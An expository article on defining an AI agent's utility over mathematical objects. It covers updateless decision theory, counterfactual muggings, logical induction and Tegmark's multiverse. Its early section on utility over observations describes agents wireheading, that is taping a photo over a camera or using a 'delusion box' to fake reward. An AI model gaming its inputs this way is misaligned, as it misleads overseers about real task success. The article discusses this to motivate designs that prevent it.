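# Preferences over mathematical structures as a specification for an AI agent

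## What it means to give an agent preferences over mathematics

Preferences over mathematical structures are one way to state an artificial agent's goal. A mathematical structure is a set of objects with relations or operations on them, such as the natural numbers with addition, or the full run of a computer program. Designers usually state goals in terms of what the agent observes or how the physical world is. Since 2009, several researchers in decision theory and AI safety have proposed stating goals in terms of mathematical objects instead: the runs of programs, the truth of sentences, or the value of a formally defined number. These proposals treat the physical world as one of these objects.

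### Utility functions and their domains

A utility function assigns a number to every item in some set, its domain, with higher numbers for the items an agent prefers. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* is a traveller who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. The domain here is three holidays. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To place Bangkok between them, offer the traveller a lottery over the other two cities and vary the odds. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. That number is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability:

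EU = (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the largest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. If Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, then setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4. The relative distances matter because a ranking of the three cities alone does not determine which gambles are worth taking.

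The formula does not restrict the domain, so the designers of an AI agent, such as one meant to make paperclips, have to choose it.

### Utility over observations

Suppose the designers mount a camera above the output tray and define utility as the number of paperclips in the picture. The domain of the utility function is then the agent's sensor readings. The agent can raise its score by making paperclips, but taping a photograph of a million paperclips over the lens also raises it and takes less work.

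Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* made this failure precise by imagining a "delusion box", a device that sits between the environment and the agent and can change any observation into any other. The agent chooses the box's settings as part of its action. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates the argument for an agent that receives a reward of at most 1 at each step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box delivers a reward of 1 every time. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). With r = 0.8 and p = 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9, and not using it is worth at most 0.82. If the box exists, exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1, so for any r below 1 the agent eventually prefers to use the box.

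Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau applied them to agents that seek to gain reward, reach a goal or predict their next observation. All three types use the box. A fourth type, which seeks knowledge, does not, but few designers want an agent with only that goal.

Researchers call the general problem wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Daniel Dewey's remedy for an agent that would seize its own reward mechanism. The agent scores every plan with its current utility function, so a plan to rewrite that function scores badly. This protects the function, but it doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the camera if the picture is the function's only input. Ring and Orseau argue that their goal-seeking agent, whose utility is a fixed function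 of its observations, would still choose the box.

### Utility over the physical world

The obvious fix is to make utility depend on the paperclips themselves. Hibbard proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, not by anything he can see. An agent built this way gains nothing from the photograph, because a correct model contains a taped-over lens and an empty tray. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove that it holds for a broad class of agents.

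The repair requires designers to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they have to supply specifications that will later match something in it. This is easy in chess, where the designers know the rules completely and can program the model in advance, and impossible when they know nothing about the environment. The physical world lies in between. Hibbard allows specifications as text, images, tables or mathematical descriptions, and accepts that they may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. For example, a definition of paperclips as bent steel wire assumes that the model contains wire. If the agent improves its physics and the new model has no wire in it, the agent faces what the field calls an ontological crisis.

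Before "the state of the physical world" can be the domain of a function, therefore, somebody has to say what the possible states are, and an exact answer is a piece of mathematics. The answer must also cover the agent. Demski and Garrabrant contrast a video game player, who acts on the game from outside and only through the controller, with an agent that is part of the environment it tries to change. A paperclip machine is the second kind of agent, because its processor is made of the same kind of matter as the tray and the wire.

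### Utility over a mathematical object

Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. Call the algorithm S and the universe W, a world program. A toy version for the paperclip agent might run for three days:

```
W():
    clips = 0
    camera = "empty tray"
    for day in 1, 2, 3:
        action = S(day)
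        if action == "bend wire":  clips = clips + 1
        if action == "tape photo": camera = "a million clips"
    return clips
```

The execution history of a program is the complete record of what the program does when it runs. For a program that starts with 1 and doubles it three times, the history contains the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. If S returns "bend wire" every day, the history of W contains the values 0, 1, 2, 3 for the variable `clips`. If S returns "tape photo" on the first day and "bend wire" afterwards, the values are 0, 0, 1, 2, and the camera shows a million clips throughout. An agent whose utility is the final value of `clips` has no reason to touch the camera.

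In this setting, the agent's choice of output has consequences inside mathematics. If S returns a certain string on a given input, every program that calls S on that input receives that string, and the rest of its run follows from it. Dai adds that the choice equally affects world programs that contain a differently written subroutine in place of S, as long as the subroutine always gives the same output as S. He calls these effects the logical consequences of the choice.

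A principle due to the physicist David Deutsch supports the idea that a program can stand for a universe. According to the principle, which Bédard (2025) presents in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, one can build a universal computer that simulates any physical process to arbitrary accuracy. This is a claim about physics, not a theorem. Even very simple rules can carry out arbitrary computations. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, can simulate any computer program. Dai's case does not depend on Deutsch's principle, since he also allows for universes that no program can compute, as long as they are mathematical objects with S embedded in them.

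The same goal can take several mathematical forms. Utility might depend on the whole history of W, on the truth of the sentence "W returns at least 3", or on the number that W returns. The domain could also extend beyond programs that might be our own universe to include every mathematical structure. If Max Tegmark's hypothesis of a Level IV multiverse is right, all of these structures exist physically.

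### What an agent can work out about its domain

An agent with preferences over mathematics has to reason about mathematical facts, and that reasoning is subject to limits from logic and the theory of computation. Bédard defines a formal theory by an alphabet, a grammar, a set of axioms, rules of inference and an algorithm that checks proofs. A proof derives a statement from the axioms by the rules, in steps a machine can check, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. In arithmetic, one axiom is that x + 0 = x, and another is that adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y. Since 1 is the successor of 0, the second axiom makes 1 + 1 the successor of 1 + 0. The first axiom gives 1 + 0 = 1, so 1 + 1 is the successor of 1, which is 2.

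Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given theory. An example in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of integers and smaller than the set of real numbers. An agent that cared whether this hypothesis is true and reasoned only from those axioms would never settle the question.

Programs raise a similar difficulty. Nobody knows whether a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes, ever halts. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever halts, and no algorithm can do this in every case. If an algorithm could, we could use it to write a program D that takes the number of a program and checks whether that program halts when given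 its own number. D then loops if that program halts, and halts if that program loops. Given its own number, D would halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

The limit also applies to proofs. Suppose a theory's theorems are all true. If the theory could prove non-halting for every program that runs forever, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never halts. So for any such theory, some program never halts but the theory cannot prove it. An agent whose utility is 1 if that program halts and 0 if it does not would wait indefinitely for an answer.

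Far more often, the agent could compute the answer in principle but has not had the time. This is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a known program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Someone who has not done the calculation is unsure of the output, even though they are not missing any observation of the outside world. If a digit is too distant to compute, it seems reasonable to assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7, but ordinary probability theory does not permit this. If the digit really is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in a consequence as in the statement that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues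 construct an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to such statements and improves them over time, but they describe it as impractical, and it does not make decisions.

The paperclip agent is normally in this position. Even with the full text of a realistic W in memory, it could not trace the run to the end, so it would have to guess how many paperclips each of its outputs leads to.

If the agent does not know which program describes its universe, it also needs a way to weight the candidates. Many proposals favour simple programs and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Bédard gives the example of the first ten billion digits of pi. Sending them at four bits each takes forty billion bits, while a program that computes them from a formula is very short. A patternless string of the same length has no description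 much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so an agent can only approximate it.

The universal prior assigns high probabilities to strings with short descriptions. A string's prior probability is the chance that a universal computer outputs it when running a program written by coin flips. If the shortest program for a string is 10 bits long, the coin flips produce that program with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the string's probability is at least that high. Other programs for the same string add to the total. For example, three 10-bit programs and four 11-bit programs together contribute 3/1,024 + 4/2,048, or 5 in 1,024. Bédard proves that, so long as no valid program is the beginning of another, the total never exceeds a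 fixed multiple of the shortest program's contribution, and the multiple is the same for every string. In this sense, a string whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) illustrates such a prior with the sequence 011011011011011, which a predictor should probably continue with a 0.

### Three questions for any proposal

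A proposal to define utility over mathematics has to answer three questions.

- What is the domain? It may be a list of programs, every mathematical structure, the truth of certain sentences, or a single number. The agent can pursue only what the domain contains.
- How does the agent's choice affect it? S is a fixed algorithm, so S(1) has one value and W has one execution history, whether or not anyone has computed them. The agent nevertheless has to compare what would happen under outputs that S does not in fact give.
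- How do the things people care about get into it? The toy program has a variable called `clips` because its author put one there. A program for a real universe would more likely track particles or fields, with the paperclips somewhere among them. Dai calls the faithful translation of preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program a major open problem.

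## Wei Dai's agent with preferences over running programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent whose utility function ranges over the runs of a list of programs. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and Dai has since called this first version UDT1.

### How the agent chooses

The designers give the agent its source code S, a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U. U assigns a single number to each vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, which lists one possible execution history for every program, in the same order as the programs. The agent receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y.

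1. For each possible output Y, it examines the programs to see how they would run if S returned Y on input X.
2. Since it usually cannot trace the runs to the end, a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability P_Y to each vector of histories.
3. It computes the output's expected utility from these probabilities.
4. It returns the output with the largest expected utility:

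Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

Suppose the list holds a single program. It makes 10 paperclips if S returns "odd" and the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, 6 if S returns "even" and the digit is even, and none otherwise. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each parity a probability of 1/2. These probabilities express logical uncertainty, since nothing in the program is random. The agent expects 5 paperclips from "odd" and 3 from "even", so it returns "odd". If it had computed the digit and found it even, it would expect 0 from "odd" and 6 from "even", and would return "even".

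Dai uses "computational consequences" to mean the effects of an output on programs that call S. An output's logical consequences also include its effects on programs with a related subroutine S′, which might return only the first bit of S's output or agree with S on only some inputs. Logical consequences matter when somebody predicts the agent, because a predictor need not run the agent's exact code.

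### The counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a reliable predictor called Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The agent sees that the coin has landed heads and has to decide whether to pay.

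Dai writes the situation as a program that takes the coin as its argument. In a shortened form it looks like this:

```
P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent's utility is the average of the final balances of P("heads") and P("tails"). If Omega predicts perfectly, the two outputs compare as follows.

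| Output of S("heads") | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mathematical intuition has to estimate Omega's accuracy by examining the prediction function. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so paying is better whenever a − b is greater than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time in either case is accurate enough to make paying the better choice.

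An agent that first updates on the coin gives tails a probability of zero. Paying then leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100, so it refuses. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted his theory, agents that follow either of the two leading decision theories also refuse when Omega asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked early enough. Causal decision theory weighs what an act would bring about, and evidential decision theory weighs what the act is evidence for.

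Dai's agent never performs the update. P("tails") does not call S, but its result depends on what S("heads") returns, so the agent takes it into account. The agent can ignore a program only if the program neither calls S on X nor depends logically on what S(X) returns, because it then runs the same way whatever the agent does.

In ordinary situations this rule produces the same behaviour as Bayesian updating. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the first two balls are red. Orders of drawing that start differently never call S with the history "red, red", so the agent can ignore them. In the remaining orders, three of the eight balls left are red, so the best answer is 3/8. An agent that answers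 this way on every draw scores about −7.98 in total, compared with −10 for one that always answers 1/2.

### Weights on programs as beliefs or as values

The factor of one half for each run of P did not come from the mathematical intuition. It is part of the agent's utility function. Preferences take this form when what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another. Each program then has its own weight p and its own utility function u:

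U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2) + …

If the weights add up to 1, they look like the probabilities that each program is the real universe.

Some preferences do not split in this way. Suppose an agent wants at least one of two universes, P1 and P2, to contain a paperclip, so U is 1 if either does and 0 otherwise. Adding a first paperclip to P1 raises U by 1 if P2 has none, but leaves U unchanged if P2 already has one. In a weighted sum, a change in P1 is worth the same amount whatever happens in P2, so no weighted sum can express this goal. A utility function on whole vectors can, which is why Dai uses it as the general form.

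In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four interpretations of the weights. The usual one is that only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. The second is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. The third is that worlds are real to different degrees, and a world's probability is how real it is. Dai leans towards the fourth, which is that all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability is how much the agent cares about it.

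His reason is that the starting weights seem arbitrary on every interpretation. A distribution that someone holds before observing anything should express total ignorance, yet any particular distribution contains some information. The universal prior, for instance, depends on which universal computer runs the random programs. Appealing to useful information that evolution has built into our genes doesn't settle the matter, because if evolution approximates Bayesian updating, it also started from a prior, which raises the same question. Arbitrary weights are less of a problem if they are values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai accepts that treating the weights as values adds another hard problem to those that values already pose.

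A commenter objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Another participant replied with a test. Suppose someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you would not then put all your money into lottery tickets, you already care more about simple worlds than about lucky ones. The test may well describe how people care, but it gives no reason why they should care that way. The designers of an AI would also still have to write the weights into its goal. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later essay that builds partly on Dai's work, reviews several definitions of probability and argues that they do not really work.

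### Choosing a whole policy

UDT1 looks for the best output for the one input it has received. This can fail when separate runs of the agent have to coordinate. LessWrong's entry gives an example in which an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

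Let q be the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that its other run says "$20". Saying "$20" is worth 20q and saying "$10" is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent says "$10" if q is below 1/3. Its other run may reason the same way, and then both get $10 when they could have got $20.

In February 2010 Dai proposed a repair, UDT1.1, which chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister states both versions formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In UDT1 the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the agent returned Y on input X. In UDT1.1 it is M(f, E), the probability of E if the agent implemented the mapping f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X) on input X. The coin example has four mappings. The two that give different answers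 for heads and tails are worth nothing, "always $10" is worth 10 and "always $20" is worth 20, so the agent always says "$20".

The repair makes the search much larger. With two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs, UDT1 compares two outputs each time it acts, while UDT1.1 compares 2²⁰ mappings, or just over a million. But McAllister notes that the calculation does not depend on the input, so the agent can do it once and remember the result.

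Choosing by policy also changes how an agent treats threats. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Retaliating now would only add to Alice's losses, so under causal decision theory she should let it go. Under UDT, she should retaliate if people rarely steal from someone with that policy, since she would then seldom have to do it.

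### Logical induction as the mathematical intuition

Dai does not specify how the mathematical intuition works. He also calls using expected utility under mathematical uncertainty a placeholder until somebody solves that problem. McAllister's version requires only that the probabilities of all possible histories add up to 1 for each input and output, so a designer still needs a method that produces sensible probabilities.

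The logical induction algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 is a candidate. It works like a stock market for mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A theorem prover supplies proven statements over time. Traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, read the prices and place orders. If a share in a sentence costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and is guaranteed $1, whatever the sentence means.

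A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets this criterion. Each day the algorithm combines the orders of a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which the combination earns almost nothing.

The criterion implies that every price converges, because if a price moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make 20 cents on each swing. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability and every theorem costs $1. The algorithm also picks up many patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them.

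The price of a sentence falls to zero in the limit only if the theory disproves the sentence. If the price of any other sentence fell to zero, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, another for less than 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares that might still pay out. So if a program never halts but the theory cannot prove this, the price of "this program halts" settles above zero.

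*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. It explains that if the market simply paid out when a proof appeared, it would price provability, so shares in a sentence and in its negation could both be worthless. Logical induction instead values shares across all assignments of truth and falsehood that are consistent with the theorems proved so far.

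These results are much less useful to an agent that has to act on a particular day. They describe the limit or the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute in general how long the agent would have to wait. Suppose a computable rule gave, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a later day on which the price is still outside that margin. One search must succeed, because a provable sentence has a proof and the price of an unprovable one settles below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no such rule can exist.

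The algorithm also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. An agent that wants to know how P runs cannot direct its logical inductor to work on P first. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate decision-making algorithm might use a logical inductor to find out which facts are related, but they call this speculative.

The mathematical intuition also has to give probabilities for outputs that S does not return. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician could answer that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic alone has permitted any answer, including that 1 = 2. A logical inductor's answers are probably reasonable while it still gives the false statement some probability, but nobody has proved that they are. In the limit, that probability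 is zero. Agents that choose by searching for proofs face a related problem.

### Whether to stay loyal to early mathematical beliefs

A logical inductor's prices change daily, and Dai's formula doesn't specify which day's prices an updateless agent should use. If an agent works out its UDT1.1 mapping on its first day and never revisits it, the agent is bound by whatever its mathematical intuition gave that day.

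The choice matters in a counterlogical mugging, where Omega uses a digit of pi instead of the coin. Before the agent computes the digit, odd and even look equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth 5,050 as before. Once the agent has computed the digit and found that it has lost, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. The argument for paying anyway is that the agent would have committed to paying before it did the calculation.

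That argument is weaker for the digit of pi than for the coin. Dai's agent has preferences about both P("heads") and P("tails"), and if the weights on these runs are degrees of caring, an agent that pays on heads is giving up money for something it values. But the digit is the same in every program, so an agent that computes it and then pays gives up money for a run that does not occur in any program on its list.

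Cole Wyeth objects to this kind of loyalty in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He argues that most priors contain mistakes, which agents with reasonable priors normally correct as they learn. An updateless agent keeps acting on its prior, so its mistakes persist. UDT's supporters disagree about how far back an agent should go for the beliefs that guide its commitments, and the strongest version goes back to before the agent existed. Wyeth thinks extending the policy to mathematical beliefs makes the problem worse, because an agent could follow a bad strategy forever just because it was once wrong about mathematics.

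Wyeth's alternative is to use evidential decision theory to choose policies. The agent commits to a policy using everything it knows at the time, including the mathematics it has done so far. He admits that this approach inherits many of UDT's problems if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. He expects the approach to do somewhat better on mathematics, since the agent may have to prove a lot before it concludes that it should rewrite itself.

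Abram Demski had proposed a different remedy in August 2024, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He imagines that Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. A policy of paying gains $4,950 a week on average by the agent's original weights, so a UDT agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened. Demski expects readers to be even less comfortable if Omega uses the same digit of pi every week.

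He also argues that UDT agents may fail to learn which problem they are facing. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to Earth and Lizard World, where lizards reward agents with a policy of refusing muggings. If the reward is $10,000, refusing is worth $5,000 on average, while paying on Earth is worth half of $4,950, or $2,475. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, no matter how strong its evidence that it is there. An agent that updated would stop considering Lizard World once it recognised Earth. Broad priors, which agents need in order to learn, contain many such hypotheses. Some may cancel out, since other imaginary creatures could reward the opposite policy, but nothing guarantees that they cancel exactly.

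Demski's "open-minded" agent applies UDT with beliefs from some earlier time, and that time moves forward without limit. Suppose it always uses its beliefs from fifty weeks ago. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays each time, because its old beliefs do not include the latest result. If Omega keeps using the toss from the first week, the agent pays fifty times, $5,000 in total, and then stops. The same rule, applied to a logical inductor's prices, would limit how long the agent acts on a mathematical belief that it has since corrected.

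Demski considers the objection that any updating makes an agent inconsistent over time. The agent's earlier self would prefer it to keep paying, and so has a reason to rewrite it. He replies that he knows of no theorem showing that even UDT agents would leave their own decision procedure unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, under certain conditions.

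His main argument does not depend on that question. Suppose the designers of an AI have narrowed the human prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster, and only the AI can find out which is right. They would want it to learn the answer and act on it rather than keep compromising between the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

The proposal does not specify how far the agent's beliefs should lag. With no lag, the agent meets the formal condition but refuses every counterfactual mugging, and with a very long lag, it can act on a mistake for almost as long as Wyeth fears. Demski does not endorse the rule as a requirement of rationality. He leaves open whether an agent that follows ordinary UDT could have a prior broad enough for learning and still do well in counterfactual muggings.

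## Extending the preferences to all mathematical structures

The agent in the previous section cares about the programs on a list that its designers supply. If the real universe is not on the list, the agent has no preferences about it. The last example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* removes the list and gives the agent preferences over all mathematical structures.

### Dai's most general case

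Dai suggests expressing these preferences as a utility function, or a ranking, over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory. A conjunction joins sentences with "and", so it describes one way that part of mathematics might be. Sentences in set theory can describe nearly everything that mathematicians study, including numbers, spaces and programs. They include "program P returns 3" and "program P has the execution history E", so preferences over programs are a special case.

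The agent then "optimizes" all of mathematics, as Dai puts it, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about. It cannot make a theorem false, but its decision is the value of S on the input X, so every sentence whose truth follows from that value depends on the decision.

Dai thinks this should be the default setting for a general decision theory because we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, or that we care about some of them directly, whether or not they exist physically.

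The first reason involves a hypothesis by the physicist Max Tegmark. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) assumes that a reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of it must make sense to aliens or computers that lack human concepts such as "particle", so it can contain only abstract entities and the relations between them. Since this is what a mathematical structure is, Tegmark concludes that our universe is one. He then asks why only this structure should exist physically, and answers that they all do. This is his Level IV multiverse, in which other universes have different fundamental equations. One objection is that the universe might have properties that mathematics does not describe. Tegmark replies that such properties would have no observable effects. Dai's argument requires only the possibility that Tegmark is right.

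One LessWrong participant objected to the second reason. He noted that the parity of the number of eyes he has open is a mathematical function of what he does, but he would not say that he controls it. If a lamp lit up whenever the number was odd, he would say that he controls the lamp. Infinitely many abstract functions depend on each of us, and he saw no reason to care about them. Vladimir Nesov, who was working on a successor to UDT, replied that the purpose of "control" in decision theory is to present the consequences of a choice so that the agent's preferences can rank them, so if an agent values abstractions, its notion of control has to cover them. His reply leaves open whether anyone does value abstractions.

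The default is less demanding than it sounds, because a utility function over all of mathematics can depend on only a small part of it, such as a single program that the designers care about. But Dai says that the larger domain requires solving his two open problems in their most general form. The agent needs a way to handle logical uncertainty in every area of mathematics, and vague human preferences must be turned into exact ones about mathematical structures.

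### A utility function on three sentences

A small example shows what such an agent can and cannot do. Take these three sentences:

- T, the twin prime conjecture: there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.
- B: the world program W returns at least 3. W is the toy program that counts paperclips over three days.
- C, the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets.

Each sentence can be true or false, so there are eight conjunctions to score. Suppose the agent receives 4 points if T is true, 3 if B is true and 2 if C is true, and a conjunction's score is the total. The best conjunction, in which all three are true, scores 9.

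The agent compares a policy of bending wire every day, which makes B true, with one of taping a photograph over the camera on the first day, which makes B false. Let t and c be the probabilities that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to T and C.

EU(bend wire) = 4t + 3 + 2c

EU(tape photo) = 4t + 2c

The first policy is better by 3 points, whatever t and c are. The agent prefers T to be true, but no output of S affects whether it is, so this preference doesn't change what the agent does or give it a reason to look for a proof. Designers who want the agent to prove the conjecture should score a different sentence, such as "S returns a valid proof of T", whose truth depends on the agent.

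A sentence beyond the agent's influence can still affect its decision if the designers combine it with one that the agent controls. Suppose three paperclips are worth 5 points if T is true and nothing if T is false, while the taped photograph is worth 3 points either way. Bending wire is then worth 5t, so the agent should bend wire only if t is greater than 0.6. This gives it a reason to study prime numbers. A proof or disproof of T would settle the question, but finding more pairs would not, because a program that searches for ever larger pairs never finishes.

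If C replaces T, the agent should bend wire only if c is greater than 0.6, but C can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. If the agent's mathematical intuition is a logical inductor that reasons from those axioms, the probability it assigns to C converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. That value depends on details of the algorithm, so two agents with the same goal and axioms could end up on opposite sides of 0.6 and never have a proof that resolves their disagreement.

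### Utilities that no proof settles and no formula defines

The value of the toy utility function is undetermined. If the standard axioms are consistent, they remain consistent whether we add C or its negation, and the total is 2 points higher with C. Designers could adopt either one as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory would still leave other sentences undecided, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Tegmark notes that the tools we use to answer the old questions also let us ask new ones that we cannot answer with them.

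Dai was not ready to give up on such sentences. In the comments on his *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), he argued that the agent may face the same difficulty with questions of obvious practical importance, such as whether P = NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians might never find acceptable axioms that settle this question, but an agent still has to decide whether to spend resources looking for a fast method. Dai suggested that if there is a principled way to make that decision, it might also work for the continuum hypothesis.

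The comparison has a weak point. A fast method is a program, so an agent that found one could use it. But a truth about C that the axioms leave open would never show up in the result of a computation in this way, so the agent could keep any value of c indefinitely without noticing if it was wrong.

Incompleteness limits what the axioms of set theory can prove, and a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski shows that the language of set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose a formula True(x) held for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. We could then construct a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold for the code number of L". L would be true exactly if it were not true, so there is no such formula.

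This rules out some utility functions. For example, designers might number all the sentences of set theory and want to give the agent 1/3 of a point if the first is true, 1/9 if the second is true, 1/27 if the third is true, and so on. In base 3, the nth digit of the total after the point is 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A formula that defined this total would therefore also define truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. The designers cannot write this utility function in the language of set theory, even though it is easy to describe in English.

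They can come close. Logicians classify the sentences of set theory by how many times "for every set" and "there is a set" alternate in them. For any fixed number of alternations, set theory can define truth for all sentences with at most that many. L causes no contradiction because the definition doesn't cover it. Few statements in ordinary mathematics need more than a handful of alternations, so a utility function with such a cap could cover most of what anyone is likely to want. The three-sentence goal doesn't need even this limited definition, since its designers can write out each sentence. But defining truth this way doesn't provide a method for finding out which sentences are true, so C remains as hard to settle as before.

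### Which structures count, and for how much

Standard set theory has no set of all structures on which to define a utility function. Any set counts as a structure, even if it has no relations on it, so a set of all structures would yield a set of all sets. From that we could form the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it did not. Dai's use of sentences avoids this problem because sentences are finite strings, which a program can list.

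Tegmark avoids the paradox by including fewer structures in his multiverse. He considers several possibilities for which structures exist physically: none, only finite ones, only those whose relations a halting program can compute, and two wider classes. He hypothesises that only the computable structures exist physically. Each has a finite description, so we can number them all. The whole collection is not itself a computable structure, so it is not one of its own members. If he is right, the continuum hypothesis describes nothing physical, because it is about sets of real numbers. A serious drawback is that virtually every successful theory in physics uses real or complex numbers, which Tegmark hopes physicists will be able to replace or derive as an approximation.

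Even with an agreed list, the agent needs to know how much each structure matters. Tegmark mentions a measure that gives a structure the weight 2⁻ⁿ if its description is n bits long, much as the universal prior does for strings. The result depends on how one encodes structures as bits, which he calls a major concern, and he sees no obvious candidate for the right encoding. Also, no general algorithm can tell whether two descriptions define the same computable structure, so it is unclear whether a structure with many descriptions should count many times.

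A LessWrong participant objected to Dai's approach, saying that nobody has a clean definition of "all structures" and that there is no canonical measure over them. Nesov replied that logic already lets us work with classes of structures. For example, the axioms of group theory describe all groups without listing them. He regarded the measure, if it is useful at all, as part of the agent's preferences, and preferences are never canonical.

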